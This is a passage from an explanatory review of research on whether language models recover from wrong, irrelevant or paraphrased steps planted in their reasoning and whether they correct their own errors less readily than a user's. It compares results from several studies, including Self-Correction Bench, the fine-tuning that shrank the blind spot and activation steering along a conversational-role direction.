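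Irrelevant text lengthened the traces far more, even though it contained no mathematical error. A Wikipedia paragraph made QwQ-32B's traces 167% longer and the smallest model's 665% longer.

Phi-4-reasoning-plus is an exception. Its traces grew by 390% after a wrong step and by 404% after a correct one, so the error wasn't what made it write so much. It also did worse than most models of its size after a correct step, which suggests that it has trouble resuming any trace that has been cut off.

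### Does doubt do the repairing?

After a change, models often wrote something like "Wait, no" before carrying on. To measure this, von Recum and colleagues had a language model read the 20 sentences after each change and mark those suggesting that the earlier reasoning contained an error or something irrelevant. In unaltered traces, it marked 15.3% of sentences. To check the marking, four people labeled 400 test sentences, and their majority label matched the language model's about 94% of the time.

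Doubt rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. It rose least when the added step was correct, but a correct step could still trigger it. When another model's correct step appeared in the two-digit-number problem, the 14-billion-parameter distilled model checked the step and accepted it, writing "Wait, actually, that's correct" and explaining why.

The researchers conclude that expressing doubt is an important way models recover. But traces that ended in the right answer contained only slightly more doubt than other traces, and how hard or confusing a case is could affect both the doubt and the outcome.

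Paraphrasing the trace removed much of its hesitant language, so that only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased part expressed doubt. The models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of the sentences they wrote next. In seven of the nine models, the traces also became 22% to 62% shorter on average. Accuracy fell most when the paraphrase came early. In maths, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was right 81.3% of the time after a paraphrase at the earliest cut, compared with 99.0% after a correct step there.

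Paraphrasing, which was meant to be harmless, reduced this model's accuracy far more than a planted error did. The amount of rewritten text can't explain this, because accuracy fell most when the least text was paraphrased. At the last cut, where almost the whole trace was paraphrased, the model was right 96.9% of the time. After an early paraphrase, the model still has to solve most of the problem, in a style that seems to discourage checking.

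Errors in the paraphrases are another possible explanation. The researchers had GPT-5.1 compare 100 paraphrases from each subject with the originals, and it judged them equivalent in 93% of cases in maths, 92% in logic and 98% in science. Garbled paraphrases could therefore account for some of the maths loss. But science had the most faithful paraphrases and still showed large losses. At the earliest cut, 55.5% of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's science continuations were right after a paraphrase, compared with 79.8% after a correct step.

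EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B fit this account less well. Paraphrasing shortened their traces by 22% and 44% but didn't reduce their maths performance. Either the paraphrased traces kept enough of the checking, or the problems were easy enough not to need it. Paraphrasing may have harmed the other models by removing expressions of doubt or by changing some other feature of the style, since it does both at once.

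The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations, to distinguish altered traces from unaltered ones. Accuracy reached 99.6% for paraphrased traces, higher than for most other changes. The researchers take this as a hint that models prefer their own style of reasoning. The result does show that the model's activations reflect the difference in style, but a probe could rely on wording alone, even if the model doesn't treat the text as someone else's.

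In the other causal test, the researchers added doubt by hand, inserting "Wait" straight after each change on the logic problems. This raised majority robustness by only 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points after wrong steps and 0.4 to 1.1 after invented facts, but most models were already so close to 100% that they had little room to improve. After an unrelated opening, where they had more room, the gain was 20.5 points at the earliest cut and 6.6 to 10.9 points at later ones. A prompt to reconsider therefore helps a model get back to its question, but this test provides little evidence about whether it helps with wrong steps.

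### Were the wrong steps actually wrong?

The example of a wrong step that von Recum and colleagues print, from the two-digit-number problem, is actually correct. If many of the other planted errors were also correct, the near-perfect scores would mean less.

They generated the wrong steps by telling Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to act as "an evil mathematician" and write a next step that sounds plausible but leads down an incorrect path. This is hard, because writing a convincing false step on an olympiad problem requires knowing roughly what the true step would be, and this model has no reasoning training. Their appendix describes checks on the paraphrases and on the marking of doubt, but none on whether the steps meant to be wrong actually were.

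The printed example of an invented fact is the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number formed by putting a 5 in front of it. For 23, the claim would give 513, but nine times 23 is 207. The model rejected the claim at once and went back to the equation given in the problem.

A little algebra shows how much faulty material would matter. Let q be the share of "wrong" steps that were in fact correct, c the success rate after a correct step, and w the success rate after a truly wrong one. If the mistaken cases behave like the correct steps used for comparison, then

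observed rate = q × c + (1 − q) × w

and so

w = (observed rate − q × c) / (1 − q)

For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in maths at the earliest cut, the observed recovery rate is 97.5% and c is 98.8%. If half of the supposedly wrong steps were actually correct, the true recovery rate would be 96.2%. If nine in ten were correct, it would still be about 86%. For the smallest model on the logic problems, the observed rate is 63.6% and c is 74.4%. If half of the supposedly wrong steps there were correct, the true rate would be 52.8%.

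The finding for larger models is therefore fairly reliable, but the figures for the smallest could be far off. Models expressed more doubt and wrote longer traces after the planted steps than after correct ones, which suggests that many of the planted steps were indeed wrong. A false step can also be harmless if nothing later depends on it, and the recovery rate doesn't separate these errors from ones that would have led to a wrong answer.

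### Wrong sums handed to 13 models

Simple arithmetic avoids this difficulty because a rule can produce steps that are certain to be wrong. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K word problems and asked them to finish each one. They used 100 problems for each of five kinds of change and ran every model on both the original and altered versions.

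| Change | Example | Average accuracy, original (%) | Average accuracy, altered (%) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sum | 42 + 14 = 54 | 96.4 | 78.4 | 58 |
| Changed unit | A time in minutes restated in seconds | 94.8 | 86.2 | 33 |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | "The problem author thinks 40+5=4" | 96.4 | 93.5 | 17 |
| Skipped steps | The text jumps to "Therefore, the answer is:" | 95.2 | 93.0 | 15 |
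| Extra steps | Remarks about birth years and favourite numbers | 97.8 | 97.4 | 6 |

A wrong sum lowered accuracy by 18 points on average, but small models lost far more than the rest. The five smallest lost between 25 and 58 points, about 41 on average, while the other eight lost about 4 on average. GPT-4o-mini is counted among the five based on an outside estimate of its size. Mistral's Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and Google's Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92% and Qwen3-235B from 99% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each got one more problem right with the error than without it, which is no real difference in a set of 100.

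In one printed example, Mark has 42 + 14 buttons and gives half away. The altered solution puts the total at 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini halved it to 27 without comment. In another, the altered solution has $40 − $7 = $89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and used $33. Many of the errors were this crude, and small models still followed them.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted a line relating model size to the share of accuracy each model kept. For wrong sums, this share rose by 0.194 for every tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 0.065 for changed units and 0.031 or less for the other changes. The trend for wrong sums is clear from the raw results, but the exact slope isn't reliable. The developers of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models don't publish their models' sizes, so the researchers had to guess them.

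Only the wrong sums directly test whether a model repairs an error. The unit changes usually produce a correct figure, such as 10,800 seconds for 3 hours. A model that continues in seconds can reach the right quantity and still be marked wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that many questions don't say which unit they want. The false claims put a wrong equation next to the correct one, so a model can ignore them. Some solutions with extra steps still contain the correct final answer, so high accuracy on them is unsurprising.

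A false claim could lead a model to a wrong answer even when the model did not adopt the claim. In one problem, a person adds 5 squats a day, and the altered text says that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B didn't use that sum, but it decided that the daily increase must itself grow by 5 each day, and answered 60 instead of 45. It had understood the question correctly when the false claim was absent.

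As in the experiment by Cui and colleagues, the models appear to have received the reasoning as text to complete, since several refer to "the partial solution" in their replies. They could start again from the beginning, and many did. The comparison also mixes models of different kinds. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal note that they did not separate the effects of reasoning training and size, and that the solutions they used had only 3 to 10 steps.

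Training may matter as well as size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy fell from 96% to 61% when it received a wrong sum. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base, was right 96.2% of the time after a wrong step in von Recum and colleagues' maths problems, compared with 96.9% after a correct one. The problems, the planted steps and their placement all differed, so this is far from a controlled comparison, but those differences are unlikely to fully explain why one model lost 35 points and the other less than 1.

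### Why are the losses from long passages so much larger?

Models could lose most of their accuracy when Yang and colleagues planted long passages in their reasoning, and Li and Goyal found an average recovery rate of only 74.9% when a model's trace switched to another question. In von Recum and colleagues' study, a wrong step usually lowered accuracy by less than a point. These experiments tested some of the same models, so differences between models cannot fully explain the gap.

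The table compares three models on maths problems that they could solve. The figures are percentages of right answers.

| Model | Wrong step, a tenth of the way in | One sentence on another topic, same place | A fifth of a trace on another question, at the very start |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 81.6 | 82.5 | 44.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 97.5 | 94.1 | 21.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 96.6 | 53.0 |

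The first two columns of figures are from von Recum and colleagues, and the last is from Li and Goyal. The passages in the last column differ from the others in several ways, so the effect of each difference needs separate evidence.

Von Recum and colleagues varied what the planted text was about while keeping the model, the problems and the cut points the same. When the planted text was a single sentence, its subject made little difference for most models but a very large one for EXAONE-Deep-32B. At the earliest cut in maths, that model was right 99.3% of the time after a wrong step and 48.7% after a sentence that opened an unrelated topic. Its accuracy after an unrelated sentence was similarly low in science (51.6%) and logic (41.0%). Yet it kept 99.1% accuracy after five wrong steps in a row. A model that is good at repairing errors can therefore still lose track of its question, and experiments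 that plant different kinds of text can give opposite impressions of the same model.

It is less certain why a wrong step and an opening on another topic have such different effects. A wrong step conflicts with the problem and the correct work around it, so a model that keeps solving the problem is likely to run into the contradiction. An opening on another topic doesn't conflict with what the model writes next. This explanation fits the results, but no one has tested it directly.

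EXAONE-Deep-32B's result shows that even a short planted text can do great damage. Whether a longer text does more harm seems to depend on the model. When Li and Goyal doubled the length of their inserted text, one small model recovered much less often and another was unaffected. Yang and colleagues also varied length, but their full-length passages ended with an answer and the shortened ones did not, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. None of these studies planted increasingly long chains of mathematical errors without also letting the model write in between.

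Von Recum et al. and Li and Goyal both planted the same kinds of text at several points in the reasoning, so the effect of position is well established for off-topic text. EXAONE-Deep-32B's success after an unrelated sentence rose from 48.7% at the earliest point to 80.4% at the latest. Its success after a correct step was above 99% throughout, so the improvement can't be due to having less left to solve. QwQ-32B's success after an unrelated sentence fell from 96.6% to 87.7%, so later placement doesn't help every model. For wrong steps, position hardly matters once results are compared with those for correct steps.

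The best-supported explanation for a large part of the gap between von Recum and colleagues' results and Yang and colleagues' is whether the model had already restated the question. Von Recum and colleagues made their earliest cut a tenth of the way into the trace, by which time a model has normally restated the problem in its own words. Yang and colleagues placed their passages before the model had written anything. Li and Goyal found that keeping the model's opening paragraph greatly improved recovery, though they tested off-topic text, not wrong steps. A restatement is also not always enough, since a single sentence diverted EXAONE-Deep-32B even though its own opening was still in context.

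**Who wrote the text.** Recovery barely changed when Li and Goyal took the distracting text from other models, or when von Recum and colleagues had one model continue another's trace. Authorship alone explains little, at least when the other author is also a reasoning model with a similar style. The damage from paraphrasing shows that a marked change of style can matter a great deal, even when the content stays the same. But style can't explain why the inserted traces in Li and Goyal's main test were so harmful, because the model being tested had written them itself.

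It is plausible, but still a conjecture, that errors are harder to repair when the planted reasoning states a final answer. Many of Yang and colleagues' passages ended with an answer, while von Recum and colleagues put wrong steps in the middle of unfinished work. In the closest test, Liao and colleagues changed only the answer in otherwise correct reasoning and found that a wrong answer was much worse than a right one in the same place. Their test doesn't show how much worse a wrong solution becomes when its answer is included, which would require comparing the same faulty reasoning with and without its last line.

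Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models, including one with 1.5 billion parameters, had solved. Most of these must have been easy for a 32-billion-parameter model, which could recover by working out the answer again. For their incorrect passages, Yang and colleagues instead left out the questions that their smallest model found easy. Harder questions could lower recovery simply because a model that starts again is less likely to succeed.

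Models don't always recover on easy problems, however. Li and Goyal's main comparison was even stricter, using only problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts, and models still failed to recover a quarter of the time. The choice of problems therefore can't explain the gap between their results and von Recum and colleagues'. It may explain part of the gap with Yang and colleagues' results, but none of these studies tested this by planting the same kind of wrong step in both easy and hard problems. The near-perfect recovery rates apply to problems that a model has already shown it can solve, but users are more likely to need the model to repair errors on problems it finds difficult.

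## Do models fix errors in a user's text more readily than in their own?

Ordinary chat models fix errors in a user's text much more readily than errors in their own, but most reasoning models tested so far do not. The main evidence is *Self-Correction Bench*, in which the independent researcher Ken Tsui put the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. The studies of single wrong steps each used only one placement, so they can't show how much placement matters.

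### One error in two places

Tsui puts the same wrong sentence in one of two places. It is either prefilled as the start of the model's reply or included with the question in the user's message, in which case the model starts a new reply. Neither condition includes an instruction to look for mistakes. In the printed example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the wrong sentence is "The answer is 3." The model told the user that 3 was wrong and gave the right sum when the sentence was in the user's message, but it ended its reply without a correction when the sentence was its own.

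The self-correction blind spot compares how often a model reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means that the model corrects errors equally often in the user's text and its own. A value of 1 means that it corrects the user's errors but never its own, and a negative value means that it corrects its own more often. If a model never corrects the user's errors, the blind spot counts as 0.

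On a set of very easy questions, R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 0.906 when the error was in the user's message and 0.462 when it was in its own reply. That is a loss of about half its accuracy, or a blind spot of 0.49 (1 − 0.462/0.906). On a set of word problems, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.889 with the error in the user's message and 0.916 with the error in its own reply, a blind spot of −0.03.

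The division is meant to distinguish a blind spot from ignorance. A model that can't add will miss a wrong sum both in the user's text and in its own, so both accuracies will be low. A model that corrects the sum in the user's text but not in its own must have had the knowledge it needed.

### Three sets of errors

The easiest set, SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5"), has 286 questions, such as which letter comes after A or which of two numbers is larger. A program generated the wrong answers, mostly by moving one place too far or picking the wrong option of two. Models would rarely make these mistakes themselves, but Tsui argues that a model that misses an obvious error is unlikely to catch a subtle one.

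GSM8K-SC has 1,313 word problems from the same collection as the problem about Janet's ducks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 put one mistake in each solution, which could be a misreading of the problem, a bad plan, or a slip in carrying out a good plan. Tsui then had a Gemini model follow each faulty solution to check that it led to the wrong answer, and dropped the six that did not.

The 448 errors in PRM800K-SC are natural in the sense that a model made them without being asked to, but they come from a version of GPT-4 solving competition problems, not from the model being tested. One problem is to count the ways 5 Democrats, 5 Republicans and 1 Independent can sit around a table if each party sits together. The solution correctly finds 2 ways to arrange the parties, but it gives 60 ways to order five people within a party instead of 120, so its final answer is 7,200 instead of 28,800.

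A Gemini model graded the results by comparing each continuation with the correct answer, and Tsui checked 100 samples from each set by hand.

### The gap in ordinary chat models

The study's best-known figure, an average blind spot of 64.5%, comes from ten ordinary chat models and four Qwen3 models with their thinking mode switched off, so it does not describe reasoning models.

The 14 models corrected an average of 91.0% of errors on SCLI5, 88.1% on GSM8K-SC and 62.0% on PRM800K-SC when the error was in the user's message. When the error was in their own replies, they corrected an average of 49.9%, 18.3% and 20.0%. Models differed greatly. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of its own SCLI5 answers, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with thinking off, each corrected 0.4%, or about one of the 286 questions.

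The table shows six of the models on PRM800K-SC. The last two columns follow from the accuracies that Tsui reports.

| Model | Accuracy, error in user's message (%) | Accuracy, error in own reply (%) | Difference (points) | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.9 | 24.6 | 11.3 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5 | 47.5 | 30.0 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 15.4 | 45.8 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 75.4 | 8.3 | 67.1 | 0.89 |
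| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 49.6 | 1.6 | 48.0 | 0.97 |

Because the blind spot is a proportion, it can hide large differences in how many errors models correct. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same blind spot, but Qwen3-32B's correction rate was 67 percentage points lower on its own errors than on the user's. Llama-3.1-8B's was only 16 points lower, because it could correct few of the user's errors. Llama-3.3-70B has the smallest blind spot of the 14 models on this set, partly because it did poorly in both conditions. DeepSeek-V3 had a larger blind spot but corrected about twice as many of its own errors as Llama-3.3-70B did.

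The main results on GSM8K-SC and PRM800K-SC are for errors planted before the model has committed to a final answer. When the planted text included the answer, the average blind spot was much higher. This supports the idea that models are less likely to revisit reasoning that has reached a conclusion, but only for models that were not reasoning. The experiments with long misleading passages could only suggest this idea.

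Where the error is placed may also explain some differences between earlier experiments. Llama 3.1 8B solved 61% of GSM8K problems when Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave it a partial solution with a wrong sum, but only 1.9% of GSM8K-SC problems with the error in its own reply. The errors were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a test that puts the error in the user's text could make an ordinary chat model look far better at self-correction than it is.

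### Reasoning models

*Self-Correction Bench* also covers reasoning models, including QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus and the Qwen3 models with thinking on. Most had a small blind spot, and some had a negative one.

The clearest comparison is between models built on the same base. The table gives accuracy when the error is in the model's own reply, averaged over the three sets.

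| Without reasoning | Accuracy (%) | With reasoning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.8 | DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8 |
| Phi-4 | 32.5 | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 12.1 | Qwen3-14B, thinking on | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking off | 10.2 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking on | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 4.6 | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking off | 33.5 | Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking on | 87.6 |

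The Qwen3 rows are the most informative because each compares the same model with thinking mode on and off. The parameters are identical in both tests, so the model can't have gained any knowledge between them. Reasoning training alone does not remove the blind spot. All four Qwen3 models had been trained to reason, but they still failed to correct most of their own errors when thinking mode was off.

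R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a clear exception, with a blind spot of 0.49 on the easiest questions. It still did much better than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, which corrected only 13.6% of its own errors on that set. Lack of ability can't explain the exception, since the distilled model was right 96.2% of the time after a wrong step in the olympiad problems used by von Recum and colleagues. A more likely reason is that an SCLI5 error is a complete answer in a single sentence, such as "The answer is 3," which leaves the model nothing more to work out. In the middle of an olympiad solution, the model has to keep working and may run into the contradiction.

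Tsui does not state whether the errors given to reasoning models were in the thinking section, and the printed examples show an ordinary reply without one. The placement affects how to interpret the small blind spots, because an error in the thinking section tests whether a model repairs its unfinished reasoning, while an error in the visible reply tests whether it will contradict something it has already told the user. Von Recum and colleagues did plant their errors in the thinking section, and most of their models lost less than a point compared with a correct step. Their study can't measure a blind spot because it has no condition with the error in a user's message, but its results make a large one in the thinking section unlikely for similar problems.

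### The token limit

Continuations in the main results were limited to 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often write several thousand, so for them the limit could make the blind spot look smaller than it is. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts its reasoning from the beginning and may run out of tokens before it answers, whereas when the error is in its own reply, part of the solution is already written. The limit would then lower accuracy mostly on the user's errors, which would narrow the measured gap between the two conditions.

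When Tsui raised the token limit to 4,096 on PRM800K-SC, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the user's errors rose from 77.5% to 93.8%. Its accuracy on its own errors rose only from 47.5% to 50.9%, so its blind spot grew from 0.39 to 0.46. The other models in the comparison changed little, and the average blind spot of all 14 was about 0.69 at both limits. None of the models was reasoning, so the comparison doesn't rule out a larger effect on models that are.

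The most the token limit could matter can be calculated for some results. R1-Distill-Llama-70B corrected 88.9% of the user's errors on GSM8K-SC and 91.6% of its own. If more tokens had allowed it to correct all of the user's errors but no more of its own, its blind spot would still be only 1 − 0.916/1, or about 0.08. The finding of a small gap is therefore reliable where accuracy was already high, but less certain on harder problems, where a reasoning model needs more tokens.

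Randomness in the output is a smaller concern, because the main results use the least random setting and Tsui found much the same pattern at a more random one.

### Ownership or a fresh start?

Moving the error from the model's reply to the user's message makes the error appear to come from someone else, and it also lets the model start a new reply instead of continuing an unfinished one. *Self-Correction Bench* does not separate these two changes, so blindness to its own errors is only one possible explanation for the model's behavior.

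The second change could account for much of the gap by itself. Several of the weakest models, including Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, often wrote nothing after the error in their own reply. "The answer is 3." is a complete reply, so it is normal for a model to stop there. When the same sentence is in the user's message, the model has to write something, and a natural response to a wrong answer is to say that it is wrong.

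One way to separate the two would be to put the error in an earlier reply by the model, follow it with a neutral message from the user, and let the model answer again. The error would still be the model's own, but the model would begin a new reply instead of continuing the one that contains the error.

### When the errors really are the model's own

In the main experiment, somebody else wrote the errors, even those in the model's own reply. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and showed them to the model as if a user had written them. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors.

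In the planted-error tests, models corrected most of the errors in a user's message but not most of those in their own replies. With natural errors, they failed to correct most even in a user's message, which is a much more serious limit than a blind spot. Suppose a model corrects 8% of its natural errors when they appear to be a user's and 4% when they are in its own reply. Its blind spot is 0.5, but removing it would fix only 4 more errors in every 100.

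The most likely reason is that a model tends to make errors on problems it doesn't know how to solve. If someone plants a wrong step in a problem the model finds easy, the model has the knowledge to reject it. A natural error often occurs where the model lacks that knowledge, and it still lacks it when the error appears in another speaker's message.

### Finding errors in someone else's reasoning

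Models can therefore miss errors even in a user's message, especially when the reasoning is long. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues collected 1,236 traces from three early reasoning models: R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The traces cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, and average 4,418 tokens. The researchers divided each trace into sections, about 16 on average, and had people with graduate degrees mark the ones that contained errors.

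They then showed the traces to other models and asked them to list every faulty section. The score, F1, combines recall (the share of faulty sections the model found) and precision (the share of sections it listed that were faulty). GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an F1 of 40.8%. It found 57% of the faulty sections, but nearly two-thirds of the sections it listed were not faulty.

Reasoning models had no advantage. R1 scored 28.4%, OpenAI's o1-preview 27.0% and o1-mini 19.9%, all below the 37.8% of GPT-4o-mini, a small chat model. Models built to score reasoning steps also did poorly, and the best of them scored 29.2%. Models that read a whole trace at once did worse as the traces got longer. They were generally best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting a bad strategy.

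He and colleagues also compared how well the three reasoning models judged their own traces and each other's. All three did worse on their own, and R1's score was 36% lower. This apparent blind spot can't have the same cause as the one in Tsui's main experiment, because the models were reading finished traces whether the traces were their own or another model's. A model may still have the misunderstanding that led to its error, which would also fit the low scores on natural errors.

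Another possible reason for the gap is that R1's traces are harder for any model to check. Only 3.1% of R1's errors were calculation errors, the kind that models find most easily, compared with 17.9% of QwQ-32B-Preview's. But this can't fully explain the gap for all three models, because QwQ-32B-Preview also did worse on its own traces, which had a higher share of calculation errors.

Models do much better on the short traces of BIG-Bench Mistake, where they only have to find the first wrong step. Von Recum and colleagues tested 18 models on it. The table lists nine of them, with the percentage of traces for which each gave the right location.

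| Model | Tracking objects | Arithmetic | Logical deduction | Closing brackets | Sorting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 82.7 | 88.7 | 64.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.0 | 90.7 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.6 | 90.3 | 66.9 | 66.7 | 53.2 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 94.5 | 89.5 | 54.3 | 52.3 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 83.8 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 38.1 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 82.9 | 76.0 | 57.2 | 15.2 | 2.8 |
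| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 86.3 | 89.4 | 31.4 | 42.4 | 30.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.6 | 55.3 | 7.3 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4 | 62.3 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 17.1 | 35.0 |

The best open reasoning models came close to o3 on arithmetic and tracking objects but fell behind it on brackets. GPT-4 was well behind them on every task, even though its prompt included worked examples and theirs did not.

The two Qwen3 models are reasoning and ordinary versions of the same design. Reasoning made a very large difference in sorting words and a large one in brackets and logical deduction, but almost none in arithmetic or tracking objects. The ordinary version was already far ahead of GPT-4 on those last two tasks, so reasoning training doesn't account for all the progress since 2023.

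R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was tested in both studies, scored between 30.7% and 89.4% on BIG-Bench Mistake and 16.3% on the long traces. The two scores measure different things, but they come from the same model, so differences between model generations can't explain the gap. The length of the traces probably contributes to it, as does having to find every error instead of only the first. Long traces also contain false starts that the writer later abandons, which makes it harder to decide what counts as an error.

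The same model shows how little locating an error has to do with recovering from it. It located the first mistake in only 31.4% of the logical deduction traces, but when von Recum and colleagues planted one wrong step in its own traces on logic problems, which included logical deduction, it reached the right answer 98.9% of the time. The smallest distilled model located the first mistake in 7.3% of traces and recovered 63.4% of the time. The traces and errors were different, and some of the planted steps may not have been wrong, but the gap is too large for these differences alone to explain, so a model can often recover from an error that it could not locate if asked.

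### Reviewing work in a fresh session

If models are more critical of other people's text than of their own, a user could exploit this by copying a model's work into a new conversation and asking for a review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), and five errors were then planted in each. One error in a script, for example, credited OpenAI with a communication standard that Anthropic created.

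Song compared four kinds of review, with three runs of each.

| Review | What the reviewer could see | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the finished work | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original instructions | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7 |

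A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session. But it was not clearly better than a single review in the same session, which is what most users would ask for. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26).

The first version of the study, from March 2026, reported an advantage over all three alternatives. Song later found that it came from the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and the single same-session review 25.7%. In the second run, the fresh session scored 25.0% and the single same-session review 28.6%. Song also excluded the third run of the single same-session review because 92% of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they may not have been the model's unedited output. With that run included, the advantage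 would have been statistically significant.

The reviews also differed in language. The model reviewed the Korean work in Korean in the original session but in English in a fresh one. English may have helped the model reason, but the scoring program compared its findings with descriptions in Korean, which could have lowered the English reviews' scores. It is unclear which effect was larger.

Song suggests that a fresh session removes the trigger for the blind spot, but the experiment does not measure the blind spot. Song explicitly asked the model to review the work in every condition, while Tsui made no such request. The fresh session also removed tens of thousands of tokens of earlier conversation, which could improve a review even if the model had no bias towards its own work.

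The single same-session review comes close to the condition missing from Tsui's experiment, because the model reviewed its own work in a new reply. It found 28.3% of the errors, compared with 27.1% in a new session. One noisy study of one model isn't conclusive, but this is the result we would expect if starting a new reply and being asked to check mattered more than whose work it was.

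## Why does a model let its own error pass?

The best-supported explanation for the self-correction blind spot is that ordinary chat models train on very few replies that contain a mistake and then correct it. It is less clear what happens inside a model when it misses its own error. Adding one word, or changing the model's activations, can lead it to correct an error it would otherwise let pass. But these experiments don't show whether the model misses the error because the words are its own, or only because it is in the middle of a reply.

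### What chat models train on

For *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui counted correction markers ("Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm") in eight public training datasets. In the five datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, the median example has none, and 95% of examples have at most one. In two large collections of reasoning traces, Mixture-of-Thoughts and OpenThoughts3, the medians are 30 and 170.

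These counts are per example, and traces are much longer than ordinary answers, so length explains part of the difference. Some of the markers are also common words with other uses. The eighth dataset, s1K-1.1, doesn't fit the pattern, because its median is also zero even though the reasoning model s1.1 was trained on it. Tsui doesn't discuss this case.

Chat models wrote 179.5% more correction markers on GSM8K-SC, and 73.6% more on PRM800K-SC, when an error was in a user's message than when the same error was in their own reply. Tsui suggests that people write and reward polished answers, and that datasets written by other models copy this preference. A model trained on this data would therefore see many replies that criticise a user's mistake, but hardly any that correct a mistake made earlier in the same reply.

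Tsui tested whether training data causes the blind spot by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 Mixture-of-Thoughts traces of at most 1,024 tokens each. Tsui used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Two passes through the traces reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

| Set | Own errors corrected, before → after (%) | User's errors corrected, before → after (%) | Blind spot, before → after |
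|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 13.6 → 61.9 | 79.7 → 67.8 | 0.83 → 0.09 |
| GSM8K-SC | 1.9 → 36.3 | 65.2 → 55.6 | 0.97 → 0.35 |
| PRM800K-SC | 2.0 → 23.2 | 18.1 → 29.5 | 0.89 → 0.21 |

On SCLI5 and GSM8K-SC, the blind spot shrank partly because the model got worse at correcting the user's errors, but mostly because it got better at correcting its own. If its accuracy on the user's errors had stayed the same, the blind spot would still have fallen to 0.22 on SCLI5 and 0.44 on GSM8K-SC.

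More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, because the length limit removed most of the mathematical ones. The model therefore probably learned a habit of going back over its work rather than new mathematics. But training on traces could also simply teach a model to write more before it stops. To check for this, Tsui fine-tuned the model on the same data with the error-correction content removed. The comparison suggests that this content accounts for a large share of the reduction. The test is imperfect because the remaining solutions still rule out wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which is a kind of trial and correction.

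R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek trained on about 600,000 examples, has almost the same average blind spot as Tsui's fine-tuned model (0.21 compared with 0.22), but it corrects many more of its own errors on the two harder sets (59.9% on GSM8K-SC and 48.9% on PRM800K-SC). A few thousand traces seem enough to close much of the gap between the two placements, but not to make a small model good at finding errors.

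### Moving the error to the user's side, inside the model

Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways at once. Tsui also tried steering, a much narrower intervention that changes only the model's activations while it runs, not its parameters or the text.

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, its activation, and passes an updated list to the next layer. Tsui ran the model on the same error in both placements and recorded the activation at the last token of the error. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over all N examples gives a vector:

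d = (1/N) × sum of (activation in the model's own reply − activation in the user's message)

Since only the placement of the text differs, d should mostly reflect whose turn the text belongs to, and Tsui calls it the conversational-role direction. From the middle layers onwards, the vectors from the three sets of errors point in more similar directions than chance would produce, so d is not specific to one kind of problem.

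The next step is to put the error back in the model's own reply and change the activation at its last token:

new activation = old activation − s × d

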